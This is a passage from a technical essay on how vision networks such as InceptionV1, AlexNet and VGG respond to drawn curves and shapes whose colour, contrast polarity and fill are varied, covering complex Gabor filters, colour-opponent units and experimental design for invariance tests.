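A more complete experiment would begin by fixing the geometry. The experimenter draws each shape once as a mask, in which every pixel has a value α from 0 for the background to 1 for the shape, with intermediate values along the edge. The colours come afterwards, from the formula

p = αF + (1 − α)B

where p is the finished pixel, F is the foreground colour and B is the background colour. Every coloured version then has exactly the same boundary, down to the softened pixels along it. Exchanging F and B reverses the contrast polarity without moving anything.

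The next step is to combine every shape with every cosmetic setting. One reasonable set of choices looks like this:

| Property | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Every 10 degrees around the circle | 36 |
| Radius | From 15 to 480 pixels | 8 |
| Fill | Thin line, thick line, filled region | 3 |
| Colour pair | Light and dark grey, red, green and blue; red with green; blue with yellow | 6 |
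| Polarity | Original, and foreground and background exchanged | 2 |

The total is 36 × 8 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 10,368 images, which a single graphics card can process in minutes. Recording a brain cell's responses to that many images would be far harder, so physiologists usually have to choose a smaller set.

Changing one cosmetic property at a time would take only 2,592 images, since it needs one standard version of each shape and eight variations on it. But it would miss effects that appear only when properties change together. For example, a unit's pre-activation might be 10 for a filled black curve, and fall by 6 if the curve is red and by another 6 if it is outlined. The unit would output 4 for either change alone, so it would seem to tolerate both. But for an outlined red curve its pre-activation would be −2, so the ReLU would output 0.

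A unit that responds less to a red curve on green than to a black curve on white may be responding to the lower contrast rather than to the colours themselves. If colours are treated as points with red, green and blue coordinates between 0 and 1, pure red and pure green are 1.41 apart, 18% less than the 1.73 between black and white. The reduction is larger in luminance, a measure of how bright a colour looks to people. By the standard formula, roughly 0.21R + 0.72G + 0.07B, the difference between red and green is 49% smaller than the difference between black and white.

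Since the two measures disagree, the experimenter has to choose one and report it. In the set above, the light and dark versions of grey, red, green and blue can all have the same difference in luminance, so comparing these four pairs isolates the effect of hue. The two colours in the red–green and blue–yellow pairs can have equal luminance, which tests whether a change of hue alone excites the unit. Swapping foreground and background in these two pairs reverses only the hues, because neither side is lighter.

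The set also needs pictures without curves, such as plain patches of each colour and straight edges in each colour pair. A unit that gives 9 for a red curve and 8 for a plain red patch is responding mostly to red, and a comparison limited to curves would not show this. Pre-activations are worth recording because they show how far below zero the responses to unmatched shapes fall. Because the detectors are fragile, the experimenter can shift each shape by a pixel or rotate it by a fraction of a degree, and use the resulting spread in responses as a baseline. A colour effect deserves attention if it is larger than that spread or has the same direction across many small shifts.

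The experimenter can use the 10,368 responses to test the strict and weak claims separately. There are 36 cosmetic settings (3 × 6 × 2), and each has a list of 288 responses, one per combination of orientation and radius. To test the strict claim, that the response stays constant, the experimenter reports the largest difference between lists for any shape, in standard deviations of the unit's activation on photographs. To test the weak claim, that the shape preference is preserved, the experimenter correlates each of the 630 pairs of lists.

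Each setting needs its own result, because an average over settings can mislead, as an average over shapes can. Suppose a unit gives 12 for curves that are light inside and 0 for curves that are dark inside. If each colour pair consists of a light and a dark version of one hue, the unit's average over the two arrangements is 6 for every pair. A chart of these averages would show no effect of hue but hide the unit's complete dependence on polarity.

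### Drawings, photographs and a dispute in neuroscience

InceptionV1 learned from photographs, very few of which look like a flat arc on a blank background. A unit might ignore colour in such a simple picture but still depend on it in a cluttered scene. Drawn curves can also push a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, where it may not behave as it does in its usual range.

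Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about the brain. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* printed two opposing essays. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) aim to explain how the brain processes what animals actually see. They argue that this requires knowing both what natural images are like and how cells respond to them. Most ideas about sensory processing, they say, come instead from simple images that vary in a few chosen properties. They consider natural images vital for further progress.

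Rust and Movshon took the other side, drawing much of their case from the history of research on the primary visual cortex. An early model described some of the cells there as a single filter followed by a threshold, much like a unit in a network's first layer. Researchers later used artificial images such as bars and gratings to find five things the model lacked, including adjustments for overall brightness and contrast, and suppression by patterns outside a cell's receptive field. According to Rust and Movshon, nobody had shown that the improved model failed to explain responses to natural images.

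That last point is weaker than it sounds, because they also concede that nobody could yet fit the complete model to an individual cell, and a model that researchers cannot fit is hard to contradict. Their argument about what to do after a failure is stronger. If a model predicts the wrong response to a photograph, researchers cannot tell from the photograph which part of the model is at fault, so they have to go back to images that vary one thing at a time.

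Movshon made the case again at a later Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. Movshon argued that just because vision evolved in the natural world doesn't mean people need pictures of that world to study vision. The symposium's organisers were less settled. They noted that realistic experiments had never been easier to run, yet the vast majority of studies still used very artificial images and tasks.

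Work on curve detectors shows that drawn images and photographs can each correct a misreading based on the other. Photographs of clocks suggested that 3b:379 might be a clock detector, but it also responds to drawn arcs with no clock present. Drawn curves made unit 406 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, look like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explained the puzzling responses. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

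Curve detectors will probably also respond somewhat differently on blank and busy backgrounds because InceptionV1 uses local response normalization, which divides a channel's activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position. Fur or brickwork activates many neighbouring channels that a blank background leaves quiet. When Gorton checked a version of InceptionV1 rewritten for another software library, small errors in the normalization significantly changed the network's behaviour. Anyone who repeats the drawn-curve test should therefore first confirm that their copy of the network matches the original.

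Despite this objection, drawings can still be used to test invariance. If a red curve and a blue curve with the same mask produce different activations, the colours must be responsible, however strange both pictures are. Such a difference disproves a constant response. Finding no difference proves less, because the result holds only for the backgrounds tested.

Networks are easy to test on a wider range of backgrounds. In the mask formula, B can be a photograph, which places the drawn curve in a natural scene. With 100 photographs, the 10,368 images become about a million, still fewer than InceptionV1 was trained on. The experimenter loses exact control over contrast, because brightness varies across a photograph, but can compare the results with those for plain backgrounds. If colour matters only in the natural scenes, adding texture, shading and other objects separately would help locate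 the cause.

### Later experiments with drawn curves

Several later studies have used the drawn-curve test, mostly to answer questions about orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used it to check their understanding of how the detectors work. They chose the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had inferred from InceptionV1, and showed drawn curves to both networks. The handmade units responded approximately like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that they had found the main steps of curve detection. But the comparison covered only radius and orientation, so the handmade and trained units might still respond differently to changes in colour or fill.

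#### Features spread across several units

Gorton applied the test to the features found by the sparse autoencoder, varying the orientation and radius of the drawn curves. Gorton did not report varying their colour or fill. Some features responded to curves in the missing orientations, and others responded almost exactly like the known curve detectors. The autoencoder split one unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, into two features that each respond to one orientation and a third that responds to both. When Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at once, the third feature's strongest activation fell and those of the other two rose, which suggests that the third feature was partly a by-product of the method.

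Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary feature and a feature for boundaries with fur, both in the same orientation. If that is right, a unit can depend on texture even when one of the features it carries does not. This evidence comes from photographs and feature visualizations rather than drawings, so it has the weaknesses of those methods. Still, it suggests testing the effects of colour and fill on features as well as units, because the results could differ.

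#### A different kind of network

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the test to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and pass information between them. The researchers again used sparse autoencoders to find features, then placed a curve in every patch and varied its angle and curvature. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles.

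Placing the curves inside patches was a sensible precaution. Another early feature, which responds to L-shaped corners, fires only when the corner lines up well with the patch grid, and not when it straddles several patches. If a colour test put red and blue curves in different positions, this effect could look like a colour preference.

The study does not report varying colour or fill, and testing either would require a different way of summarising the responses. For each angle, the researchers took the largest activation across all patches and all images with that angle, which shows whether some curve at that angle excites the feature. If they had also varied colour, a feature that responded only to red curves would have produced the same plot as one that responded to every colour. They also traced the inputs of a feature for the upper half of a curve back through line features to colour-contrast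 features in the first layer. Colour differences therefore contribute to the response, but tracing the inputs does not show whether curves of different colours produce equal responses.

#### One continuous representation

Fel and colleagues used drawn curves to study the block of directions that stays active for every orientation. They rotated a curve through a full circle in 1,800 steps of 0.2 degrees and recorded the block's contribution to the layer's activations at each step. The block gives a list of numbers for each orientation, whereas a single unit gives only one. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and as the curve turns, this point traces a closed loop.

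To describe its shape, Fel and colleagues wrote the loop as a sum of waves, or harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ)

Here θ is the orientation of the curve, m(θ) is the block's contribution, and m₀, aₖ and bₖ are fixed lists of numbers. The first harmonic repeats once per turn, the second twice and the third three times. They account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance respectively. The first harmonic is enough to represent orientation alone, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise might explain the others. They kept the first harmonic, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance, so noise is not a plausible explanation.

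The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve detectors respond to both. It also fits Cammarata and colleagues' earlier finding that curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b respond strongly around one orientation and weakly around the opposite one.

Only orientation varied in this experiment. Fel and colleagues studied lighting, but with rendered objects and a different network. One could test colour and fill by repeating the full turn for each setting and comparing the resulting loops. If the loops coincide, the block's response does not depend on colour or fill. If a red curve produces a smaller copy of the loop centred on the same zero point, shape and colour combine as a product. If it produces a loop of the same size in a different place, they combine as a sum. A shift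 may affect some units and not others, because it changes a unit's activation only if the unit has a nonzero weight in the direction of the shift.

Fill could change the loop's shape as well as its size. A thin straight line looks the same after half a turn, so any response to it must repeat twice per turn and has no first or third harmonic. The edge of a filled region looks different after half a turn because its light and dark sides swap. Gently curved outlines are close to straight lines, so they might produce a weaker first harmonic than filled shapes with the same curvature. In that case, the shares of 59%, 18% and 12% would partly reflect the drawing style, and a unit might be worse at distinguishing opposite curves when they are outlined than when they are filled.

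## How early layers come to ignore the direction and colour of an edge

Researchers can use drawn curves to find out what a curve detector responds to, but to learn how the network computes the response, they read the weights and follow the arithmetic from layer to layer. In InceptionV1, the weights contain a simple mechanism that makes some units respond to an edge whichever side is darker. This mechanism only partly removes the effects of colour and fill.

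### Why one filter is not enough

Most units in InceptionV1's first layer are either colour-contrast units or Gabor filters. Colour-contrast units respond where one colour meets another. Each Gabor filter has weights that form parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, and responds to edges in one orientation.

No choice of weights lets a first-layer unit fire for both polarities of an edge and stay silent for a uniform grey patch. Take a patch that is dark on the left and light on the right, and a second patch with the sides swapped. Their average is a uniform grey. The unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its pre-activation for the grey patch is halfway between those for the two edges. If the pre-activations for both edges exceed some threshold, the one for the grey patch does too.

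In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) gave a related proof for edges between arbitrary colours and checked it experimentally. They generated 5×5-pixel patches, half with a diagonal edge between random colours and half with random noise, and trained one unit to distinguish the two types. After 1,000 rounds of training, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A small network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9%.

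### Adding filters with opposite signs

In InceptionV1 and other vision networks, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) measured this in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, by computing the cosine similarity between each filter and the most nearly opposite filter in the same layer. Exact opposites have a similarity of −1. In the first layer, the values were far more negative than for random filters. They moved towards zero in deeper layers, so the pairing is mainly a property of the first few layers.

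Shang and colleagues suggest that a network that needs both edge polarities has to learn a separate filter for each because the ReLU erases negative values. *Curvature Blindness from Polarity Breaks and Orientation Channel Fragmentation in V1* (2026) describes a similar division in the brain's primary visual cortex, where separate groups of simple cells respond to dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges.

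In InceptionV1's second layer, units known as complex Gabors add the two partners together. Let z = w·x be the weighted sum that one filter computes from a patch x, leaving out the bias. The partner has weights −w, so its sum is −z. After the ReLU, the total is

ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−w·x) = |w·x|

If z is positive, the second term is 0 and the total is z. If z is negative, the first term is 0 and the total is −z. In both cases, the total is the size of z without its sign. The two-pixel detector gave 0.6 for one polarity and 0 for the other. With a partner added, the total is 0.6 for both.

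This step is unusually easy to find in the weights because the second layer's filters cover only one position, so a single number connects each first-layer channel to each second-layer unit. A complex Gabor has positive weights from both partners. It also has positive weights from other Gabor filters in similar orientations, which makes it less sensitive to the edge's exact position. A striped filter gives positive values for an edge at some positions and negative values at others, where its partner gives positive values.

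The responses to the two polarities are equal only if the two weights are. With weights of 1 and 0.8, the edge produces a response of 0.6 in one polarity and 0.48 in the other. Such a unit fails the strict test of constant response, but its responses still rank edge orientations in the same order for both polarities. If both partners have the same negative bias, the pair ignores faint edges equally in both polarities. InceptionV1 also pools and normalizes the first layer's output before the second layer uses it. Pooling preserves the symmetry between polarities, because reversing the edge only swaps the two partners' maps. Normalization can disturb it slightly, because the partners have different neighbouring channels.

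Olah and colleagues call this kind of design "unioning over cases". They describe a more elaborate version in later layers of InceptionV1, where some units detect left-facing dog heads and others detect right-facing ones. The two groups inhibit each other, and both excite later units that respond to a head facing either way. The edge detectors need no inhibition, because z and −z cannot both be positive.

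Adding the partners' responses discards the information about which side of the edge was lighter. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the ReLU only splits a pair's response into a positive and a negative part, so the two channels together still contain everything that w·x did. Shang and colleagues measured the effect of discarding the sign on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. An ordinary network had an average error of 38.5%. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value lowered it to 37.2%, while keeping ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) as separate channels lowered it to 33.8%. This last network had twice as many parameters as the ordinary one, but a version with half as many as the ordinary one still reached 36.2%. Polarity is evidently useful for recognising objects, so it is unsurprising that trained networks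 keep both signs in the first layer and combine them only in some later units.

### When colours cancel

Dropping the sign of w·x does not help if w·x is zero. Suppose a filter weights red, green and blue equally, and an orange-red region (200, 50, 0) meets a green one (50, 200, 0), on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The three values sum to 250 on both sides, so the filter and its partner both give 0. The edge is obvious to a person, but a complex Gabor built from this pair does not respond to it. Hansen and Gegenfurtner's measurements of photographs showed that such edges are not rare.

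Detecting this edge requires a colour-opponent filter, which gives some colours positive weights and others negative ones. Red minus green is 150 on the orange-red side and −150 on the green side, a difference of 300. But the same filter gives 0 for an edge between black and white, because red and green change together. The table shows three kinds of filter, each paired with its negative so that only the size of the change matters.

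| Edge | Red + green + blue | Red − green | Blue − average of red and green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) to white (255, 255, 255) | 765 | 0 | 0 | 765 |
| Orange-red (200, 50, 0) to green (50, 200, 0) | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Blue (0, 0, 250) to olive (125, 125, 0) | 0 | 0 | 375 | 375 |

A unit that adds all three pairs responds to any change of colour, in either direction, because every change alters at least one of the three sums. With only two pairs, some changes would go undetected. However, the three-pair unit responds more than twice as strongly to the black–white edge as to the orange–green one. If the three kinds of filter share an orientation, the unit can rank edges by orientation in the same order for every colour pair and still fail the strict test.

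Trained networks contain opponent units. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) cites a study by Rafegas and Vanrell in which units selective for two colours typically paired red with cyan, blue with yellow or magenta with green. Each pair sets one of the three colour channels against the other two. A red–cyan filter, computed as red minus the average of green and blue, gives 175 for the orange-red and −50 for the green, so it detects the edge between them that the equal weights missed.

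Le and Kayal designed a unit that avoids the cancellation by dropping the sign within each colour channel before adding:

activation = b + α₁|w·R| + α₂|w·G| + α₃|w·B|

Here R, G and B are the patch's red, green and blue values, the α's are positive weights, and the numbers in w sum to zero so that uniform brightness has no effect. If each α is 1 and w takes a simple difference, the orange–green edge gives 150 + 150 + 0 = 300.

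They put these units in the first layer of a network and tested it on photographic negatives, which reverse every edge and replace every colour with its opposite. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.8% on normal images to 32.7% on negatives. With the new units, it fell only from 77.5% to 76.3%. The units lowered accuracy on normal images by about five percentage points because they remove absolute colour, which helps to tell frogs from ships. The ordinary network's drop on negatives also limits what one can conclude from finding a unit that ignores polarity, because other units evidently pass on polarity, colour or both, and the final answer depends on them.

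### Edges tied to particular colours

Filters in an ordinary network often combine an orientation with a particular pair of colours. Le and Kayal displayed the first-layer weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10. One filter matched a diagonal edge with deep orange above and light blue below, and another matched the same diagonal with light orange and deep blue. The network with the redesigned units had only one copy of each shape and used the freed capacity for thin lines, corners and groups of parallel lines.

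Le and Kayal also looked for colour-independent edge detectors in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. For each of several orientations, they generated 10,000 edges between random colours and as many patches of noise, then measured how accurately a single threshold on a unit's activation could separate the two. The best units reached about 56% in the first layer, 60% to 63% in the second and, depending on the orientation, 87% to 98% in the third. These are upper limits, because they chose both the unit and its threshold using the test images. Overall, only 18% of units reached 75%.

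Le and Kayal conclude that VGG-16's representation of edges depends on colour. That is true of most units, but the best ones in the third layer are nearly independent of it, even though the network wasn't trained for this. A unit could also rank orientations identically for red–green and blue–yellow edges and still fail the test. If it responded five times as strongly to the red–green edges, a threshold low enough to detect the blue–yellow ones might also pick up noise. A complex Gabor built only from filters with equal colour weights would rightly do badly, since it misses edges whose colours cancel.

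Training partly determines how strongly a network depends on hue. In *The Shape of Events*, an ordinary ResNet-34 classified 73.9% of normal photographs correctly, but averaged only 61.8% over ten rotations of hue. The researchers trained a second ResNet-34 partly to match the answers of a network that had learned from event-camera recordings, which register changes in brightness and contain no colour. Its accuracy was 69.7% on normal photographs and 65.4% over the rotations. Training a ResNet-34 to match a network that had learned from line drawings of edges, extracted from ordinary photographs by a standard algorithm, gave 66.1% over the rotations, so the event camera was not essential.

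Few of the second network's early channels responded visibly to hue, but the average correlation between the red, green and blue weights in its first-layer filters was close to the ordinary network's. An average can hide changes in a few filters, so a small number of important ones may account for the difference in hue response.

### From edges to boundaries

Colour-contrast units in InceptionV1's first three layers mostly respond to a change between near-opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. In mixed3a, the fourth layer, many units instead compare a colour with the absence of colour. Black-and-white detectors also appear there. Almost all their large weights are negative and come from units that detect colours, so they roughly compute

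NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 …)

For example, such a unit with a bias of 10 and weights of −1 outputs 10 for a grey patch, where every colour input is 0. A single colour input of 12 lowers the pre-activation to −2, so the unit outputs 0.

Black-and-white detectors respond to the absence of colour, which complicates a common test. Converting a photograph to greyscale removes the colour inputs to later units, but it also activates these detectors. If a shape detector's activation changes after the conversion, the cause may be the lost colour or the new signal from the black-and-white detectors. Replacing one hue with another of similar strength largely avoids this problem.

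Mixed3b, the layer that contains 3b:379, also has boundary detectors, which respond where one object or surface ends and another begins. They combine several cues, including colour contrast and the fineness of the pattern on each side. The fineness cue comes from units such as the fifteen that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports in mixed3a. These units respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as sharp fur in front of an out-of-focus lawn.

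Boundary detectors largely ignore the direction of a change across an edge. They respond to a red object on a grey background and to a grey object on a red one, and to fine detail whether it is inside or outside the boundary. Like complex Gabors, they respond to either of two opposite cases, but the cases are arrangements of surfaces rather than of light and dark. There is less evidence for this than there is for curve detectors. The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's early units into families relied on weights, photographs and feature visualizations, and spent only a few minutes on some units.

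A boundary detector of this kind still needs a difference between the two sides, so it may respond only weakly to a thin outline.

### Why ignoring polarity does not settle fill

One row of pixels is enough to show the problem. If 1 is paint and 0 is paper, a row across a filled shape might be 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0, and the same row across its outline 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0. A narrow edge filter subtracts each pixel from the next. A wider filter, with weights −1 −1 +1 +1, subtracts the sum of two pixels from the sum of the next two.

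| | Filled | Outlined |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Narrow filter | 0 +1 0 0 0 −1 0 | 0 +1 −1 0 +1 −1 0 |
| Sum without signs | 2 | 4 |
| Largest value without sign | 1 | 1 |
| Wide filter | +2 +1 0 −1 −2 | +1 −1 0 +1 −1 |
| Sum without signs | 6 | 4 |
| Largest value without sign | 2 | 1 |

For the narrow filter, the filled shape has two edges and the outline has four, because each line has an edge on both sides. A later unit that adds up the filter's responses to these edges responds twice as strongly to the outline as to the filled shape, even though it ignores polarity completely. If it takes the largest response instead of the sum, it responds equally to both.

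Dropping the sign removes one extreme effect of fill. A unit that detects only changes from paper to paint, reading from left to right, does not respond at the right-hand boundary of a filled shape, where the row changes only from paint to paper. It does respond to the outlined version, because the row changes from paper to paint at the inner side of the line. After adding the response of the unit's partner, which detects the opposite change, both versions produce a signal there, although the outline's total is twice as large.

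The wide filter reverses the result. It covers both the line and the paper beside it, so part of the line's effect is lost. The filled shape produces a larger sum than the outline and a peak twice as high. Removing the fill can therefore strengthen or weaken a unit's response, depending on how wide the line is compared with the filter and whether later layers add responses or take the largest.

Curve detectors in mixed3b combine early filters of many sizes and kinds, so this arithmetic cannot predict their responses to outlines. Their preference for different colours on the two sides of a curve would tend to weaken the response to an outline, as with the wide filter, while the outline's extra edges would tend to strengthen it. An experimenter who finds equal responses to outlines and filled shapes at one line width should try other widths, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

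### A curve detector written by hand

Olah and colleagues traced how the curve detectors in mixed3b use simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights between an early curve unit and a later one in the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights lie along a curve. So at each point on the preferred curve, an early unit that detects a short arc with the matching tangent excites the later unit. Early units for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. The grids omit one ReLU between the two layers, and many smaller weights remain unexplained.

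The hand-written network in *Curve Circuits* tests this account. Olah describes it in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* as a reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. A short Python program filled in the weights.

The hand-written network's rough match with InceptionV1's units on drawn curves is evidence that combining edges into lines and small arcs, and then into larger arcs, is enough to produce most of the learned units' tuning for shape. The match does not show that InceptionV1 uses only these steps. *Curve Circuits* reports that shape units receive input from increasingly sophisticated texture and cosmetic units in successive early layers. Such inputs could make a learned curve detector respond more strongly to fur or to contrasting colours without changing its tuning for plain drawn arcs. The hand-written network also copies individual units,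 whereas Gorton found curve features that no single unit represents.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write the weights of small networks directly, with no training and no way to run them. To recognise handwritten digits, Astra designed detectors for strokes, bars and loops, a reasonable description of what digits look like. The networks classified 50% of digits correctly, against 97% for a trained network of the same size. A plausible account of a visual task can thus fail badly when turned into weights, which makes the success with curves more impressive.

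The same experiments show why similar behaviour does not prove similar wiring. Astra and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote a network that played the video game Breakout well. The networks followed similar plans but were wired differently. Each used about 5% of its available weights, while a network trained on the game used nearly all of its weights.

Editing the trained network shows more directly which connections it relies on. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing animal heads and necks from InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A similar edit could test the account of polarity by cutting the connections from one Gabor filter in each pair to the complex Gabors. 3b:379 should then lose much of its response to curves of one polarity and keep its response to the other. If the unit still responded equally to both, the network must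 have another way to ignore polarity.

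## Simple shapes and silhouettes in deeper layers

A drawn arc tests a detector on one piece of a boundary, but physiologists who study V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system, more often test with whole closed shapes. Many V4 cells respond to a particular boundary feature, such as a sharp point, at a particular place around an object's centre. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet in the same way. Their experiment is informative about shape tuning in deep layers but much less so about colour or fill, which they did not vary.

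AlexNet has five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (FC6 to FC8), in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Pospisil and colleagues tested one unit per convolutional channel and every unit in the fully connected layers, 22,096 units in all.

### A model of curvature and position

The test set came from an earlier study of V4 cells and contained 51 simple closed shapes, most of them at several rotations, for a total of 362 images. Every shape was filled with white on a black background. The largest circle was 32 pixels across, so the shapes fitted inside the receptive fields of all layers except Conv1.

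To summarise each unit's 362 responses, Pospisil and colleagues fitted a model that physiologists had developed for V4. It describes each point on a shape's boundary by two numbers. The curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and the angular position a is the direction of the point from the shape's centre. The predicted response to shape i is

Rᵢ = k × maxⱼ [exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) × exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²)]

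Here j indexes the boundary points and k sets the overall scale. The two exponentials are bell curves, one centred on the unit's preferred curvature μc and the other on its preferred position μa, with widths σc and σa. The model scores every point and keeps only the highest.

The responses of unit 113 in Conv2, for example, fit a preference for a sharp point (μc = 1, σc = 0.39) at the upper left (μa = 135°, σa = 23°). The model predicts the full response k for a shape with that point. Turning the shape by 45 degrees lowers the predicted response to the point to 0.15k, and a blunter bulge at the upper left, with a curvature of 0.5, has a predicted response of 0.44k. The correlation between the model's predictions and the unit's real responses was 0.78.

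For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four parameters (65,536 combinations) and kept the combination that correlated best with the unit's responses. A search that large might find a decent fit to any set of responses, so they also shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 shapes and fitted the model again. The correlation was below 0.07 for 99% of units with the shuffled responses, and above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real ones.

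A second control used a copy of AlexNet with random weights. Only 14% of its units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest correlations found in the trained network. Good fits therefore depend on training, not just the architecture.

A V4-like unit should also keep its shape preferences when the shapes move. Pospisil and colleagues measured this with a score that compares a unit's responses to the shapes at different positions. The score is 1 if the response is separable into shape and position, and 0 if the responses at different positions are uncorrelated. Unit 113 scored low. When the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, the overall strength of its responses was still 87% of the maximum, but their correlation with the responses at the centre was close to zero, so the unit now preferred different shapes. Typical scores matched those of V4 cells only in the last four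 layers.

The best unit on both measures was number 3591 in FC7, which responds most strongly to a concavity near the top of a shape. Its correlation with the model was 0.77 and its position score was 0.91, close to the best values in the V4 recordings (0.80 and 0.97, from different cells).

### One rendering cannot show invariance

None of these scores measures whether a unit ignores colour, lighting or fill. The model's inputs are curvature and position, so it predicts the same response to a shape whether the shape is white, black, red or outlined. Pospisil and colleagues fitted it only to filled white shapes, so their data could not contradict that prediction. Two units with identical responses to the 362 images would get identical fits even if one responded equally to black shapes and the other didn't respond to them at all.

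For a single filter on the pixels, reversing the polarity does something more drastic than weakening the response. Let α be a shape's mask, 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. A white shape on black has pixel values α and gives the pre-activation z = b + Σwα. A black shape on white has pixel values 1 − α and gives

z′ = b + Σw(1 − α) = (2b + Σw) − z

The term in brackets is the same for every shape, so the filter ranks the black shapes in the opposite order from the white ones, and its responses to the two sets have a correlation of −1. If the curvature model fitted the responses to white shapes with a correlation of 0.78, the same parameters would give −0.78 for the black ones. Units in later layers can avoid this reversal by adding filters of opposite sign, as InceptionV1's complex Gabors do, but a good fit to white shapes does not show that a unit does this.

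Some of AlexNet's well-fitted units evidently keep the sign of an edge, meaning which side is brighter. Pospisil and colleagues searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that produced the highest and lowest responses. Unit 20 in Conv3 (Conv3-020) responded most to the upper border of bright forms, such as flames. The patches that suppressed it most showed the upper border of dark forms, often dark hair on a head. The boundaries are similar but the contrast is reversed, as expected if the unit keeps the sign of the edge. Another Conv3 unit responded to the rounded lower borders of light objects, particularly dog paws, and a Conv5 unit responded to the tops of white dogs' heads.

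These examples do not show how common such a preference is. Pospisil and colleagues examined the ten units in each layer whose responses to white shapes were most like those of V4 cells, and this choice favours units that respond to bright things. They assume that black shapes on white would have turned up more units that prefer dark forms. In addition, 13% of all units gave zero to every white shape, and some of those might respond well to black or coloured shapes. A survey with both white and black shapes would have to repeat the selection of units as well as the measurements.

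They did vary brightness, and lowering the white from 255 to 100 made little difference to the overall range of responses. They attribute this to AlexNet's normalization layers. The test is useful evidence that the results do not depend on extreme contrast, but it pools all the units in a layer, which could hide changes in individual units. It also did not change the polarity or the fill.

The position score could easily be adapted to cosmetic properties by comparing lists of responses across colours or fills instead of positions. Pospisil and colleagues name selectivity across colours, which physiologists have reported in V4, as a property still to check in the network. They also ask whether units that seem to encode curvature are in fact selective for the texture or colour of a few kinds of object.

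### When the best photograph beats the best shape

Comparing responses to shapes and photographs gives a rough idea of how much the units respond to features that the simple shapes lack. For each of the ten most V4-like units in a layer, Pospisil and colleagues divided the largest response to any photograph by the largest response to any shape. The average ratio was about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in FC6 and FC7, and more than 8 in FC8. Only two units, both in Conv4, responded more to a shape than to any photograph. They were selective for bright circular regions and responded most to the large white circle.

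The twofold ratio in the earlier layers is weak evidence for cues other than shape, because the comparison used 50,000 photographs but 362 shape images. If a unit's responses to both sets followed the same exponential distribution, the largest of 50,000 responses would still be, on average, about 1.8 times the largest of 362. The photographs may also contain a closer match to the unit's preferred boundary than any of the 51 shapes.

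The number of images is much less likely to explain ratios of 4 to 8. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that units in the fully connected layers respond to many properties associated with a category, including texture and colour as well as shape. In FC8, each unit corresponds to one of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. The ten most V4-like units in that layer corresponded either to animals with pointed ears, such as the red wolf and the kit fox, or to rounded things, such as golf balls and bathing caps. The drawn shapes that each unit responded to most strongly suited its category, with concavities between sharp points for the wolves and rounded tops for the balls. The shapes never led AlexNet to assign a high probability to any category, although photographs sometimes did.

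### Silhouettes and outlines

Because the last layer gives the network's answer, its dependence on colour or fill can be measured by changing a picture and seeing whether the answer changes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, did this with silhouettes of 20 animals and 20 manufactured objects. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's first five choices out of 1,000. VGG-19, a classifier with 19 layers, gave these results for four versions of the same 40 silhouettes:

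| Version | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 20 |
| Red on white | 9 |
| White on black | 7 |
| Outline only | 3 |

The boundary is the same in every row, so VGG-19's answers depend heavily on colour, polarity and fill. For example, VGG-19 recognised a black cannon, but its top five choices for a red one included "fire engine" and not "cannon". Baker and colleagues suggest that black silhouettes are recognised best because the training photographs include more black objects than red or white ones, and some objects photographed against a bright light. AlexNet recognised 15 of the black silhouettes.

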